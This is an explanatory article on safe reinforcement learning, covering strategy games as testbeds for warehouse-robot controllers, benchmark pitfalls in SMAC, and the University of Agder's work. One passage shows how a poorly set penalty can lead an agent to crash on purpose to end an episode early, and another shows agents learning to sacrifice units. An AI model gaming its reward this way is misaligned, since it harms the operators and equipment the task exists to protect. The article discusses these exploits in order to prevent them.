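# Safe reinforcement learning in real-time strategy games as a testbed for industrial control

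## Why train industrial controllers in a game

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher. Safe reinforcement learning is the study of how to keep such a program from doing serious damage, both during training and in use. Much of this research uses video games, where mistakes cause no real damage. The most extensive work aimed at industry comes from Per-Arne Andersen, Morten Goodwin and Ole-Christoffer Granmo at the University of Agder in Norway. They train programs in real-time strategy games and in game-like simulators of industrial systems, with robotic storage warehouses as their main case.

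### A robot learning on the grid

An automated storage and retrieval system (ASRS) is a warehouse in which robots store and fetch goods. In the design discussed here, bins stand in stacks with no aisles between them, and wheeled robots run on a grid of rails across the top. To fetch an item, a robot drives to the right stack, lifts out the bin and carries it to a port, where a person takes the goods. If the bin lies under others, a robot has to move those first. Many robots share the grid, and a hand-written program, the existing controller, normally decides which robot goes where.

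Suppose an untrained learning program, the *agent*, takes over one of these robots. At each clock tick it chooses an *action*, either driving one cell in any of four directions or waiting. The *state* is everything about the warehouse that affects what happens next, such as the position of every robot, the contents of every stack and the open orders. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number set by the designer, for example +10 for a delivered bin, −10 for a collision and a small deduction for every tick. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and learning means changing that rule.

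A robot on its way to the port earns nothing until it arrives, so the next reward alone is a poor guide. The agent therefore tries to maximise the *discounted return*, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) a discount factor a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, delaying a +10 delivery by ten ticks lowers its present value to about 9.0, and a delay of a hundred ticks lowers it to about 3.7. Faster deliveries count for more, but a long trip can still be worthwhile.

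These pieces form a *Markov decision process*, the standard mathematical description of the problem. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and the discount factor. Solving it means finding the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all possible random outcomes. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. Whether that holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. Robot positions alone are not enough, because a robot at full speed and a robot at rest in the same cell will be in different places a moment later. Adding the speeds fixes this particular problem.

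A real robot seldom observes the whole state. Its sensors cover a few cells, a neighbour's position report may arrive late, and a bin may have jammed without anyone noticing. This is called *partial observation*. Several different states could produce the same observation, so the agent does better if it remembers what it saw earlier.

### Why it has to crash

The collisions come from the way the agent finds its policy. In Q-learning, one of the simplest methods, the agent keeps an estimate of the return that follows each action in each state. After every step it moves the estimate a fraction of the way, here a tenth, towards what it has just experienced. Suppose another robot is directly ahead, and the agent rates driving on at 0, because it has never tried it, and waiting at −3, because waiting has made deliveries late. It drives on, crashes, and receives a reward of −10. The estimate for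 driving on falls to −1, which is still higher than −3. Three more crashes lower it to −1.9, −2.7 and then −3.4, at which point the agent prefers to wait.

That makes four crashes for one arrangement of the robots. Ten robots on a grid of twenty by twenty cells can stand in about 10²⁶ arrangements, too many for any agent to work through one at a time. *Deep* reinforcement learning replaces the table of estimates with a neural network, which applies what it learns from one arrangement to similar ones. This greatly reduces the number of crashes, but the total is still far from zero.

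Collisions continue even after the agent has learned to avoid them, because it still has to *explore*, which means trying actions it rates lower to learn what they lead to. If it always took the action it currently rates highest, it would never discover a faster route. In a common method called epsilon-greedy, the agent acts at random a small fraction of the time. Suppose that fraction is one action in twenty, and one of the five possible actions leads into a neighbouring robot. However good its policy has become, the agent will then hit its neighbour about once in every hundred ticks it spends beside one, or about ten thousand times in a million such ticks.

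The agent described so far is *model-free*, meaning it learns only from experience of the environment. A *model-based* agent also learns or uses a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The agent can use this model to check whether a risky move would cause a collision before making it. The Agder group trains its dynamics model on demonstrations.

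Even a fully trained agent may keep crashing if it is *risk-neutral*, meaning that it maximises average reward and gives no separate weight to rare bad outcomes. Suppose a detour around a busy part of the grid always returns 10, while a short cut returns 11, except on the one trip in a thousand that ends in a collision and returns −100. The short cut has the higher average, about 10.9, so the agent takes it. On a site with a thousand such trips a day, this policy causes about one collision a day.

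### The safe-exploration problem

An agent that needs thousands of crashes to learn cannot be trained on a real warehouse grid, where one collision can start a fire. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) traced a fire on 16 July 2021 at the online grocery company's warehouse in south-east London to a collision between three robots on the grid. London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021) reported that fifteen engines and around 100 firefighters attended, that some 800 staff had left before they arrived, and that crews needed more than thirteen hours to bring the fire under control. Bateman's *Ocado warehouse fire caused by robot collision delays online food orders* (2021) reported that customers' orders ran late. The outcome was still fairly mild, since by Ocado Group's account nobody was hurt, the fire damaged less than one per cent of the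 grid, and the site was running again two days later. The incident is evidence of the harm a crash can do, but it has no bearing on how well learned controllers drive.

Most later work on this difficulty uses the framing from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper defines an accident as a case where a designer had a certain task in mind but the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. It sorts accidents by where the process went wrong. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, the right objective may be impractical to check often, or the objective may be correct but the learning itself may cause harm. *Safe exploration* belongs to the third category. It is the problem of how an agent can try things out without doing harm that outweighs what it learns.

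In an Atari game, exploration can at worst lose some points or damage the player's character. In the physical world, a bad action may destroy the agent or leave it in a state it cannot escape, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" names industrial control systems among the places where this could be serious. Epsilon-greedy exploration makes no attempt to avoid such actions. The paper adds that more sophisticated methods might do worse, since an agent that consistently follows a bad plan for a long time can get into more trouble than one that acts at random.

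Engineers often simply forbid dangerous actions. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot helicopter with a built-in routine that takes over and gains height whenever the helicopter comes too close to the ground. They accept that this works where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all beforehand, but they doubt that it extends to an agent running a power grid. A warehouse lies between the two. A rule against driving into an occupied cell takes a few lines of code, and any sensible operator would have one. It does not cover two robots that enter the same empty cell at the same moment, a robot whose reported position is a second out of date, or a traffic jam in which every move is legal but no robot can get out. It is still a good objection that simple rules might be enough, and anyone who reports that a learned agent avoids collisions should be able to say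 what such a rule would have achieved without learning.

Three other approaches listed in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" come up again in the Agder work: replacing average reward with a criterion that accounts for rare disasters, starting from expert demonstrations so that the agent has less to discover itself, and moving exploration into a simulator. The paper also suggests building a suite of toy environments with pitfalls that careless agents fall into and clever ones can foresee. It warns that if the catastrophes are too specific to the suite, agents will learn those particular traps and nothing more general.

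The problem is still open. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the same need to prevent catastrophic failures by learning agents in applications such as driving and healthcare, and cites the 2016 paper on this point.

### What a strategy game offers

In a real-time strategy (RTS) game, players gather resources, put up buildings and command many units at once. They all act at the same time instead of taking turns, and they usually cannot see the whole map. StarCraft II is the best-known example in research. These games broadly resemble a warehouse, where many machines move at the same time towards a shared goal, with incomplete information and some randomness. How far the resemblance goes needs to be checked feature by feature.

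According to the University of Agder's (2022) summary of Andersen's doctoral dissertation, ordinary agents put people and equipment at risk because they learn by trial and error. Training them in a real-time strategy game removes that risk, since losing a unit does no real harm and the researcher can restart the game.

The second advantage is speed. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of experience, and a game can run faster than the system it imitates. A simulator running a thousand times faster than real time covers a year of round-the-clock warehouse operation in under nine hours.

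Games also make experiments repeatable. If the researcher fixes the game's random seed, two agents can face the same orders from the same starting positions, which leaves fewer possible explanations for a difference in their results. These conditions are harder to repeat on a real floor, where wheels wear, batteries age and orders change from day to day.

Training in a game is cheaper than training in a warehouse, but some games are still expensive, which weakens the financial case for using them. Agents have reached superhuman play in StarCraft II, but according to the University of Agder summary, the algorithms behind this are costly and hard to train. This puts them out of reach for many research institutions and makes them difficult to apply in industry. *Reinforcement actor-critic learning as a rehearsal in MicroRTS* (Manandhar and Banerjee, 2024) describes RTS games as fertile ground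 for AI research but reinforcement learning as data-hungry, and works on a technique that needs fewer samples.

Training in a game removes the danger of the training itself, but the finished policy can still be dangerous, depending on how faithful the game was. Yang observes in the Delft dissertation *Risk Aversion and Guided Exploration in Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that many real problems have no sufficiently faithful simulator. For much the same reason, Amodei and colleagues thought that some exploration in the real world would probably always be necessary. Their claim for simulation, more modest and more defensible than the university's, was that an agent could learn there what danger looks like and then explore more cautiously outside.

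### What the Agder group set out to do

University of Agder's *computer games for researchers to develop ai* traces the programme to a "dream algorithm" that Andersen developed during his master's studies. The algorithm needed little data because it made up its own game scenarios to learn from. Andersen finished that degree in 2017 and defended his dissertation, *Advances in Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Strategy Games and Industry Applications*, on 29 April 2022, with Goodwin as main supervisor and Granmo as co-supervisor. The three continued the work in a journal article on safe and sustainable reinforcement learning for RTS games, which the University of Agder's *Per-Arne Andersen* page lists under 2024.

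The dissertation has three aims, each addressing a problem Andersen saw in the field. The first is to provide suitable environments. Researchers could choose between computationally heavy commercial games and lighter ones that offered little control over difficulty, so he built six new environments. They include Deep RTS, a configurable strategy game, and Deep Warehouse, a simulator where the goal is to move as many items as possible by vehicle through a three-dimensional storage grid. He gathered them in one toolkit, CaiRL.

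The second aim is to learn from fewer samples. For this he proposed two methods, the Dreaming Variational Autoencoder (DVAE) and ORACLE, which learn to imitate how a game works. An ordinary agent can then practise at high speed inside the imitation. ORACLE handles more complicated games, including StarCraft II, but it is harder to balance training time against detail.

The third aim is to make decisions safer, using two further methods, S-DVAE and S-ORACLE. The agent explores in the learned model of the game, not in the game itself. According to the University of Agder summary, this reduced how often agents failed during training and required no unrealistic assumptions about the goals of learning.

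The experiments try to avoid crashes in the game, even though these do no real damage, because the game stands in for the plant. Researchers can let an experiment fail a thousand times, but every crash by the agent in the game is treated as though it had wrecked something. The agent may crash freely only in a learned model of the game. The experiments thus follow a procedure that somebody might later use with real machinery: record the existing controller, learn a model from the recordings, train the agent inside the model, and only then let it control the equipment.

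Andersen did not try to complete that procedure or build a controller that a warehouse could install, and the dissertation's warehouse results come from a simulator. The university's article mentions trials of the dream algorithm in industrial settings where early detection of faulty production matters, but detecting a faulty product is very different from steering a fleet of robots.

Two easily confused questions remain: whether an agent can be made to fail less in the game, and whether an engineer can learn anything about a plant from the agent's success there. Researchers can settle the first by experiment, provided they say what counts as a failure and whether they counted failures during training or after it. Amodei and colleagues treat the second separately from safe exploration, as a problem of distributional shift, in which an agent may behave badly, and with full confidence, in surroundings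 that differ from those it trained in. Their example is a cleaning robot whose habits from the office are dangerous on a factory floor.

A warehouse agent trained in a simulator could learn a following distance that is unsafe for real robots. If simulated robots stop instantly at the edge of a cell, the agent may learn to follow the robot in front at a distance of one cell, without a collision in a million trips. A real robot carrying a full bin on steel rails may need two cells to stop.

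## Checking that the game resembles the industrial task

An engineer who wants to apply a result from a strategy game to a warehouse should start the comparison from the warehouse, because starting from the game tends to produce a list of features that may not matter to the industrial task. The first step is to list what makes the industrial task hard for a learning agent, with numbers where possible, such as how late position reports arrive, how many robots share the grid, and how often a bin jams. The second is to test whether the game contains each difficulty in a form the agent has to deal with.

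Published lists of obstacles help with the first step, since nobody wrote them to justify a particular game. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes nine. One is that the agent must learn on the real system from limited samples, often because no simulator exists. Another is that safety can matter much more than maximising return. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) formally defines eight of them, all but explainability, and supplies test environments for each.

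### Seven features that both sides share

Andersen's dissertation lists seven features that real-time strategy games share with industrial tasks. The table gives an example of each feature from a game and from industry. The last column describes an experiment that could show the feature makes no difference in the game.

| Feature | In a strategy game | In a warehouse | A check |
|---|---|---|---|
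| Delayed reward | A worker trained in the first minute helps to win a battle in the twentieth | A robot earns nothing for a bin until it reaches the port | Train an agent that values only the next reward; it should do worse |
| Partial observation | Fog hides the parts of the map that no unit can see | Sensors cover a few cells, and a jammed bin sends no signal | Show the agent the full state; it should do better |
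| High dimension | Hundreds of units, each with a position, health and current order | Thousands of bins, plus the position, speed and load of every robot | Hide groups of inputs one at a time; most should matter |
| Long planning | Gold pays for barracks, and barracks produce an army | A popular bin at the bottom of a stack costs time weeks later | Shorten the agent's planning horizon; it should do worse |
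| Simultaneous actions | All players' units move at the same time | Two robots enter the same empty cell in one tick | Let units move in turn; the task should get easier |
| Randomness | Some attacks miss | Orders arrive in no fixed sequence | Let the agent see only the clock; it should fail |
| Learning safely | An exploring agent loses units | An exploring agent wrecks robots | Train an agent with no penalty for catastrophes; it should cause many |

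The game and the industrial task can share a feature but differ greatly in its scale. *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* puts a typical StarCraft game at 25 minutes and 24 frames a second, or 36,000 frames. With a discount factor of 0.99 per frame, the reward for winning at the end is worth only about 10⁻¹⁵⁷ of its full value when the game starts, so the agent would need intermediate rewards or much longer time steps. At the same discount per tick, the reward for a warehouse delivery 100 ticks away keeps about 37% of its value.

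The number of possible joint actions differs just as much. Ontañón and colleagues assume 50 to 200 units with about ten sensible actions each, which gives between 10⁵⁰ and 10²⁰⁰ joint actions per frame. Twenty warehouse robots with five actions each have about 10¹⁴. A full strategy game is much harder than a warehouse in these two respects, so a method can fail in the game for reasons that would never arise in the warehouse. Smaller scenarios within the game can match the warehouse more closely.

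### Present on paper, absent in practice

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) shows why the checks matter. It consists of 14 StarCraft II battle scenarios in which each learning agent controls one unit, and it became the most popular benchmark for teams of agents. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes SMAC's agents as acting only on local observations, so the benchmark appears to be partially observable. StarCraft also has some randomness.

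Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *SMACv2*, tested whether either feature made a difference. They trained two versions each of MAPPO and QMIX, two leading methods for training teams. In one version, the units received the usual observations. In the other, each unit received only its own identity number and the current timestep, so it could do little more than memorise a schedule of moves. This second version should lose a battle with enough randomness, because it cannot react to what happens. On several maps it did as well as the first, and on all but four maps at least one of the two methods learned a good policy this way. The units always started in the same places with the same team-mates, so a memorised schedule often worked.

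A second experiment supported the same conclusion. Ellis and colleagues hid every observation and tried to predict a trained QMIX agent's estimates of future reward from the timestep alone. The typical error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average estimate for most of a battle and peaked at about 15 per cent.

They also give a stricter definition of partial observation. Hidden information is *meaningful* if one agent can see it and another needs it for a present or future decision but neither knows it nor can infer it. For example, one warehouse robot might see a spilled bin on a cell that a second robot, still out of sensor range, is about to cross. In SMAC, the units see so far that most of what matters is visible to all of them. A warehouse that sends every robot the same complete and current map may also have little meaningful hidden information, in which case a game with heavy fog of war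 is the wrong model for it.

SMACv2, the revised benchmark, randomises the teams and their starting positions, so a policy whose only input is the time step no longer succeeds. A warehouse simulator can have the same flaw as the original benchmark. If every training run uses the same random seed, the orders are always the same and the agent can memorise a timetable of routes. It is safer to vary the seed during training and keep a separate set of fixed seeds for comparing agents.

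### Mistakes a player can recover from

Andersen concedes that players of strategy games can often recover from their mistakes, which is probably the analogy's weakest point. Replacing a lost worker takes some gold and half a minute, whereas a collision between warehouse robots can stop the whole grid, and the one at Erith started a fire.

How the game scores lost units affects what the agent learns as well as how much damage it does. Good players sacrifice units on purpose. Suppose losing a scout lowers the score by 50 points, but the information it gathers first raises the expected score by 80. An agent that maximises reward will send the scout, which is the right choice in the game. After enough of these trades, the agent learns to sacrifice units whenever the expected gain exceeds the loss, which no warehouse operator wants a controller to do.

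One remedy is to end the game at the first serious loss, but this can give the agent a reason to crash. Suppose each tick carries a penalty of 0.2 and 200 ticks remain, with no delivery in reach. With a discount factor of 0.99, the penalties for carrying on total about 17. If a collision carries a penalty of 10 and ends the episode, the agent does better by crashing. The designer has to set the collision penalty higher than any total the agent could avoid by ending the episode early.

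How much harm a mistake does is also a matter of degree in both settings. Most warehouse mistakes are recoverable, such as a bin in the wrong stack or a jam that staff can clear, and some game mistakes are fatal, such as losing the last worker with no gold to replace it. An engineer can measure this harm by removing one unit at a random moment while the existing controller plays a game, letting the controller finish, and comparing the final score with that of a run from the same seed without the removal. The engineer can repeat the test with a robot in the warehouse simulator. If the loss typically lowers the score by 2 per cent in the game and 40 per cent in the warehouse, losing a unit is a poor stand-in for a collision. The engineer can then look for game situations where a loss lowers the score by about as much as it does in the warehouse, or add hazards to the map that have this effect.

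### Enemies instead of colleagues

In most strategy games an opponent tries to destroy the agent's units, whereas warehouse robots share one goal and their trouble comes from getting in each other's way. Ontañón and colleagues repeat an early list of six research challenges for these games, two of which, opponent modelling and adversarial planning, concern the enemy. Collaboration between several AI programs, also on the list, matters most on a grid full of robots, but researchers had hardly studied it when Ontañón and colleagues wrote.

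Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about SMAC and a popular football simulator in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Complex Fully Cooperative Tasks*. Both reward skills such as surviving enemy attacks, which matter little in a fully cooperative task like warehouse work. Such tasks depend more on exploring together and timing actions precisely.

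Researchers can make the game more like the industrial task by leaving out the enemy. *Towards Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Industry-near Environments* (Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo, 2019) tests its method in Deep RTS on a task scored only by how much wood the agent harvests before a time limit. Harvesting wood is closer to fetching bins than fighting a battle is, but it lacks much of the danger and unpredictability that made the game attractive as a testbed.

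It also matters whether one agent controls every unit or each unit decides for itself. In the same paper's warehouse experiment, twenty robots on a 30-by-30 grid all ran the same policy. If two such robots meet head-on and observe the same thing, they choose the same action, so both wait or both advance. They need some randomness, a memory of earlier events, or an identity number to break the tie. A single agent that commands a whole army doesn't have this problem, because it can tell one unit to move and the other to wait. Success with such an agent is therefore weak evidence about robots that decide separately.

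### Wear, faulty sensors and people

Ordinary strategy games leave out some industrial difficulties entirely, such as wear. A robot that stopped within one cell when new may need two after a year of use, while a game unit moves the same way in its thousandth match as in its first. In *Gym4ReaL*, Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) find that benchmarks in general share this gap because they tend to be fully observable and *stationary*, meaning that the rules of the environment never change. A designer can add wear to a game by lengthening the units' stopping distance slightly every few hundred episodes without telling the agent.

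Researchers can also add sensor faults to the game. *Attention-Based Recurrence for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Stochastic Partial Observability* (2023) introduces MessySMAC, a version of the StarCraft battles that flips the sign of measured values with a set probability and makes the starting conditions more random, because real systems are messy and observable only through noisy sensors. Real faults, however, often take other forms, such as a position report that arrives a second late or a broken sensor that keeps repeating its last reading. An agent that copes with flipped signs may still act on a frozen reading as if it were correct, so it is better to inject faults copied from the plant's maintenance records.

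People are harder to add. A technician may step onto the grid to free a stuck robot. A designer can represent the technician with a neutral unit that wanders around and must never be harmed, but its movements will be based on the designer's guess about how technicians behave, and any result about avoiding people will depend on that guess.

According to Andersen and colleagues, Deep Warehouse also does not behave identically to a real system but is adequate for determining training time and performance. Neither of those is a measure of safety. They leave open how an agent would act in situations outside its data, such as a fire or a collision between agents.

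### Counting states

The dissertation also compares the game and the industrial task by counting how many states each can be in. One case is a grid of 20 by 20 stacks, about 13 bins deep, which comes from *Simulating Storage Policies for an Automated Grid-Based Warehouse System* (Beckschäfer, Malberg and colleagues, 2017). If each of the 400 stacks can have any of 13 heights, there are 13⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁴⁵, combinations. Twenty robots, ten of each of two types, can stand on the grid in about 10³⁸ ways.

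The dissertation adds these two numbers, but it should multiply them, because any arrangement of bins can occur with any arrangement of robots. In the same way, three heights and four positions make twelve states, not seven. The product is roughly 10⁴⁸⁴. Adding 10³⁸ to 10⁴⁴⁵ makes a negligible difference, so the dissertation's total in effect leaves out the robots.

A bigger problem is that 13⁴⁰⁰ counts only the heights of the stacks and ignores where each bin is, which a robot needs to know to fetch a particular item. If the grid is full and all 5,200 bins differ, they can be arranged in 5,200! ways, or about 10¹⁷⁰⁶⁷. The same warehouse therefore has 10⁴⁸⁴ states or more than 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰, depending on what one counts.

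The dissertation's larger case, a grid of 255 by 255 stacks with 19 possible heights each, has about 10⁸³¹⁵⁰ configurations. Andersen compares this with estimates of 10¹⁶⁸⁵ to 10³⁶⁰⁰⁰ for StarCraft II, which makes the warehouse look far more complex. The lower estimate matches a calculation for the original 1998 StarCraft by Ontañón and colleagues, whom the dissertation cites. They placed 400 units on a map of 128 by 128 squares, which gives 16,384⁴⁰⁰, and said that including health, energy and current actions would raise the number. The upper estimate is more doubtful, because 36,000 appears in their survey as the length of a game in frames and may have become an exponent by mistake. The comparison is therefore between stack heights in one system and unit positions, or possibly game length, in another.

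Even correct state counts would be a poor measure of difficulty. A panel of 1,000 lamps has about 10³⁰¹ states, but one line of code can switch them all off. A corridor of 100 cells has only 100 states, but if one of two actions in each cell leads forward, the other leads back to the start, and the only reward is at the end, an agent acting at random gets through in about one attempt in 10³⁰.

*Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) proposes a more useful measure of difficulty. The *effective horizon* is roughly how far ahead an agent must search before random play from that point on is enough to reveal the best next action. Across 155 problems, the paper's estimates of how much experience an agent needs tracked the actual performance of PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement learning method. All 155 problems were deterministic, so the paper did not test cases like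 a warehouse with random orders. Even a perfect measure of difficulty would not show that the game resembles the industrial task, because two tasks can be equally hard and have nothing else in common.

### Matching failures and rankings

Comparing how agents fail is more informative. The engineer lists the types of failure in the plant's incident log, such as two robots entering the same cell, a robot following too closely or a robot acting on an old position report. The engineer then sorts the agent's failures in the game under the same headings. If most units in the game die from enemy fire, a method could halve the failure rate there without preventing any of the types of collision that occur on the grid.

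*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) tests a *shield*, a program that blocks actions too likely to end in disaster, on a game in the style of Pac-Man and on a warehouse with several corridors. The danger in the game is a ghost. In the warehouse, the agent's inputs include whether another unit is one step or three steps away. Both tasks are therefore about avoiding another moving body in a narrow passage, which makes them a suitable pair to compare. However, the main measure was the score during learning, which combines safety and speed. Separate collision counts would make the comparison stronger.

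The other useful evidence is whether the same methods do well on both sides. If they do, the game can help an engineer choose a method even if it looks nothing like the plant. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, ran nine methods on five StarCraft battles and on three versions of a simulated robot warehouse. Each robot sees only the three-by-three block of cells around it and earns a reward only for a completed delivery. These are the average returns over the tasks in each group, worked out from the paper's results:

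| Method | StarCraft battles | Robot warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 18.7 | 32.5 |
| VDN | 18.1 | 0.4 |
| QMIX | 17.9 | 0.2 |
| IQL | 16.7 | 0.4 |
| IPPO | 16.5 | 23.9 |
| IA2C | 14.5 | 13.7 |
| MAA2C | 13.2 | 17.1 |
| COMA | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| MADDPG | 8.2 | 0.4 |

MAPPO was the best method in both StarCraft and the warehouse, but with the methods ranked second and third in StarCraft, the warehouse robots delivered almost nothing. The rank correlation between the two columns is −0.07, or about 0.24 if the five methods that barely learned in the warehouse are counted as tied. Both figures are too low for StarCraft rankings to reliably predict warehouse rankings.

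Papoudakis and colleagues attribute the collapse of VDN and QMIX to rare rewards. These methods learn how much each agent contributes to the team's reward, which is hard when that reward is nearly always zero. Agents are rewarded often in the StarCraft battles but rarely in the warehouse, so checking the first row of the feature table would have revealed the mismatch before any training. Shorter training may also have contributed, because methods that reuse old experience, including these two, received a tenth as many steps as the others. However, they did well in StarCraft under the same limit. Papadopoulos and colleagues later compared more methods on a wider range of cooperative tasks and also found that many of the methods that performed best in StarCraft and football could fall behind standard ones.

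The Agder group's results are mixed in the same way. Andersen and colleagues compared DVAE-2, the second version of their Dreaming Variational Autoencoder, with PPO and with DQN, a deep form of Q-learning. DVAE-2 scored highest in Deep Warehouse, PPO in the Deep RTS wood-harvesting task, and DQN in Deep Line Wars, another of the group's strategy games. But DVAE-2 learned from fewer samples than the other two methods in both Deep Warehouse and the harvesting task. On this evidence, results in Deep RTS were a better guide to how quickly a method would learn in the warehouse than to how well it would finally perform.

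## Choosing the game and building in hazards

After listing the plant's difficulties, an engineer needs a game that reproduces them. No strategy game comes with a warehouse's dangers built in, so someone will have to change the rules, and ease of modification matters more than fame. The game also needs to run fast, because catastrophes should become rare as the agent learns, and measuring rare events takes many games. If one game in a thousand ends in a catastrophe, a researcher needs about 100,000 games to see a hundred of them.

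### The candidates

StarCraft II is the most complex option. Its research interface offers the full game as well as mini-games that run on the same engine. Each mini-game is a short task, such as collecting minerals, that exercises one skill.

MicroRTS reduces the genre to two players, a few buildings and four kinds of mobile unit on a small grid. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes the usual version, a map of 16 by 16 cells with 27 features per cell, fully visible to both players. The research platform ELF includes a small version of StarCraft called Mini-RTS, as well as capture the flag and tower defence games.

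The Agder group built two candidates. In Deep Line Wars, each player sends units across a grid and builds towers to stop the opponent's units. The units find their own way, so the game is of little use for studying how to steer vehicles. Deep RTS is closer to a conventional strategy game. Workers harvest gold, lumber and oil, buildings produce more units, and a player wins by destroying every enemy unit. It has six battle maps for two to six players, and three solo tasks: building up a score, harvesting resources and raising an army.

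| Game | Frames a second | Hidden information | Changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II and its mini-games | 60 to 144 | Yes, in the full game | Custom maps and scripted events, but a closed engine |
| microRTS | 11,500 | Optional | Open source and small |
| ELF Mini-RTS | 36,000 | Yes | Open source, built for customisation |
| Deep RTS | 24,000 to 7,000,000 | Optional | Open source, with switches for many rules |

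A less obvious difference is how much low-level control the engine handles. *Gym-μRTS* (Huang, Ontañón and colleagues, 2021) compares the StarCraft II research interface with its own interface to microRTS. In StarCraft II, an agent selects some workers and sends them to a mineral field. The engine then finds the path, and the workers keep harvesting until they get another order. In Gym-μRTS, the agent has to order every step, such as moving one cell north.

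The second kind of control is much better for studying collisions. If the engine's path-finder steers units around obstacles, the agent never makes the decision that could cause a crash, so a low crash count reflects the path-finder's performance more than the agent's.

### What the frame rates mean

The speeds in the table come from Andersen's dissertation. Andersen cautions that some engines ran under a speed cap. Common monitors refresh 60 or 144 times a second, so the StarCraft II figures probably reflect the display's refresh rate rather than the engine's maximum speed.

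The cap on StarCraft II's speed exaggerates Deep RTS's advantage. In *Deep RTS*, Andersen, Goodwin and Granmo (2018) claim learning about 50,000 times faster than in existing RTS games, which is roughly the ratio of Deep RTS's 7,000,000 updates a second to StarCraft II's capped 144. But Deep RTS reaches 7,000,000 only in its smallest configuration. On the largest map, with up to 20 units per player, it manages 24,000 updates a second, about 170 times the capped StarCraft II figure and fewer than ELF. Path-finding takes much of the computing time, and that time rises steeply as units are added. An experiment with many vehicles will therefore run nearer the lower speed unless the researcher switches path-finding off.

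The two versions of the *ELF* paper also report the platform's speed differently. The preprint (2017) gives 40,000 frames a second per processor core, while the conference version (Tian, Gong and colleagues, 2017) gives 165,000 on a laptop, which is about four times the per-core figure.

Past a certain point a faster engine hardly helps, because the agent's neural network takes time too. Suppose the network needs one millisecond per decision and decides once every ten ticks. At 24,000 ticks a second, the ten ticks take 0.42 milliseconds, so the whole cycle takes 1.42 milliseconds. At 7,000,000 ticks a second, the cycle takes 1.00 milliseconds. Making the engine about 290 times faster makes training only 1.4 times faster. Huang and colleagues trained their best agent for 300 million steps in 63 hours, or about 1,300 steps a second, although the game alone runs at 11,500 frames a second.

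The slowest and fastest engines still differ enough in speed to determine what a researcher can measure. A six-player game on the largest Deep RTS map lasts 15,000 to 20,000 ticks, which takes under a second at the lower speed, so 100,000 games take about 20 hours on one machine. A StarCraft game of 36,000 frames takes just over four minutes at 144 frames a second, so 100,000 games take about 290 days.

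### How well programs play

In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II and beat professional players. According to Huang and colleagues, its training used 50,400 processor cores and 3,072 cores of Google's specialised AI chips for 44 days. The ordinary processors alone account for about 53 million core-hours.

Their own microRTS agent used three virtual processor cores and one graphics card for about 60 hours, or roughly 190 core-hours. It outplayed every bot they tried from past competitions and won 91 per cent of its games. The conditions were much easier, though, because the agent played on a single map, always started in the same corner, and faced no hidden information or randomness.

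Hand-written programs won most of the five annual microRTS competitions held before 2023. That year, RAISocketAI became the first deep reinforcement learning agent to win. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) describes the agent. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) lists TMA as the 2024 winner.

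Policies written as programs are a newer alternative to neural networks trained from scratch. *InnateCoder* (2025) uses foundation models, large models trained on broad data, to help construct such policies. In 15 pairings on a 16-by-16 microRTS map, with 300 million training steps for each side, the Gym-microRTS agent's best result was five wins and five losses. Programs also have an advantage in industry because an engineer can read one before using it to control a robot.

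In StarCraft II, many researchers now use language models, which receive the game as text and reply with orders. These models are usually tested against the game's built-in opponent, which has ten levels. *Society of Mind Meets Real-Time Strategy* (2025) notes that most of the language models in an earlier test beat level 5. *JEV-Star* (2026) reports two victories at level 7, the highest that doesn't cheat. That result is well short of AlphaStar's wins over professionals, but the approach relies on general-purpose planning instead of weeks of training in the game.

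JEV-Star uses a fast model to pick each action from a list of legal options, and GPT-6 to set goals, spending priorities and the conditions for attacking or retreating. The fast model alone could keep choosing affordable actions and never save enough to expand its base, or switch back and forth between attack and retreat.

The division also helps with delay, the main difficulty for language models in these games. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (2026) traces the delay to the volume of information in a game state, which makes the model's input long and its answers slow. The benchmark *Orak* (2025) avoids the problem by pausing StarCraft II while the model works. Engineers can't pause a warehouse this way, and a robot travelling at three metres a second moves six metres if the model takes two seconds to answer. An engineer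 who reads that a language model plays a strategy game well should check whether the game kept running while the model worked.

Learning from experience is the other weakness. According to *LLMs Are Not Good Strategists, Yet Memory-Enhanced Agency Boosts Reasoning* (2026), no earlier agent for high-level StarCraft II strategy learned from its own games in a structured way. That may overstate the gap, since *SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) had already presented a self-improvement framework for the same game.

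A hazard study needs only a competent program to record, because the Agder procedure starts from an existing controller. One of the scripted microRTS winners would be enough. Playing strength is also a poor guide to safety, since a win rate does not measure how many units the winner lost needlessly.

### Adding lava

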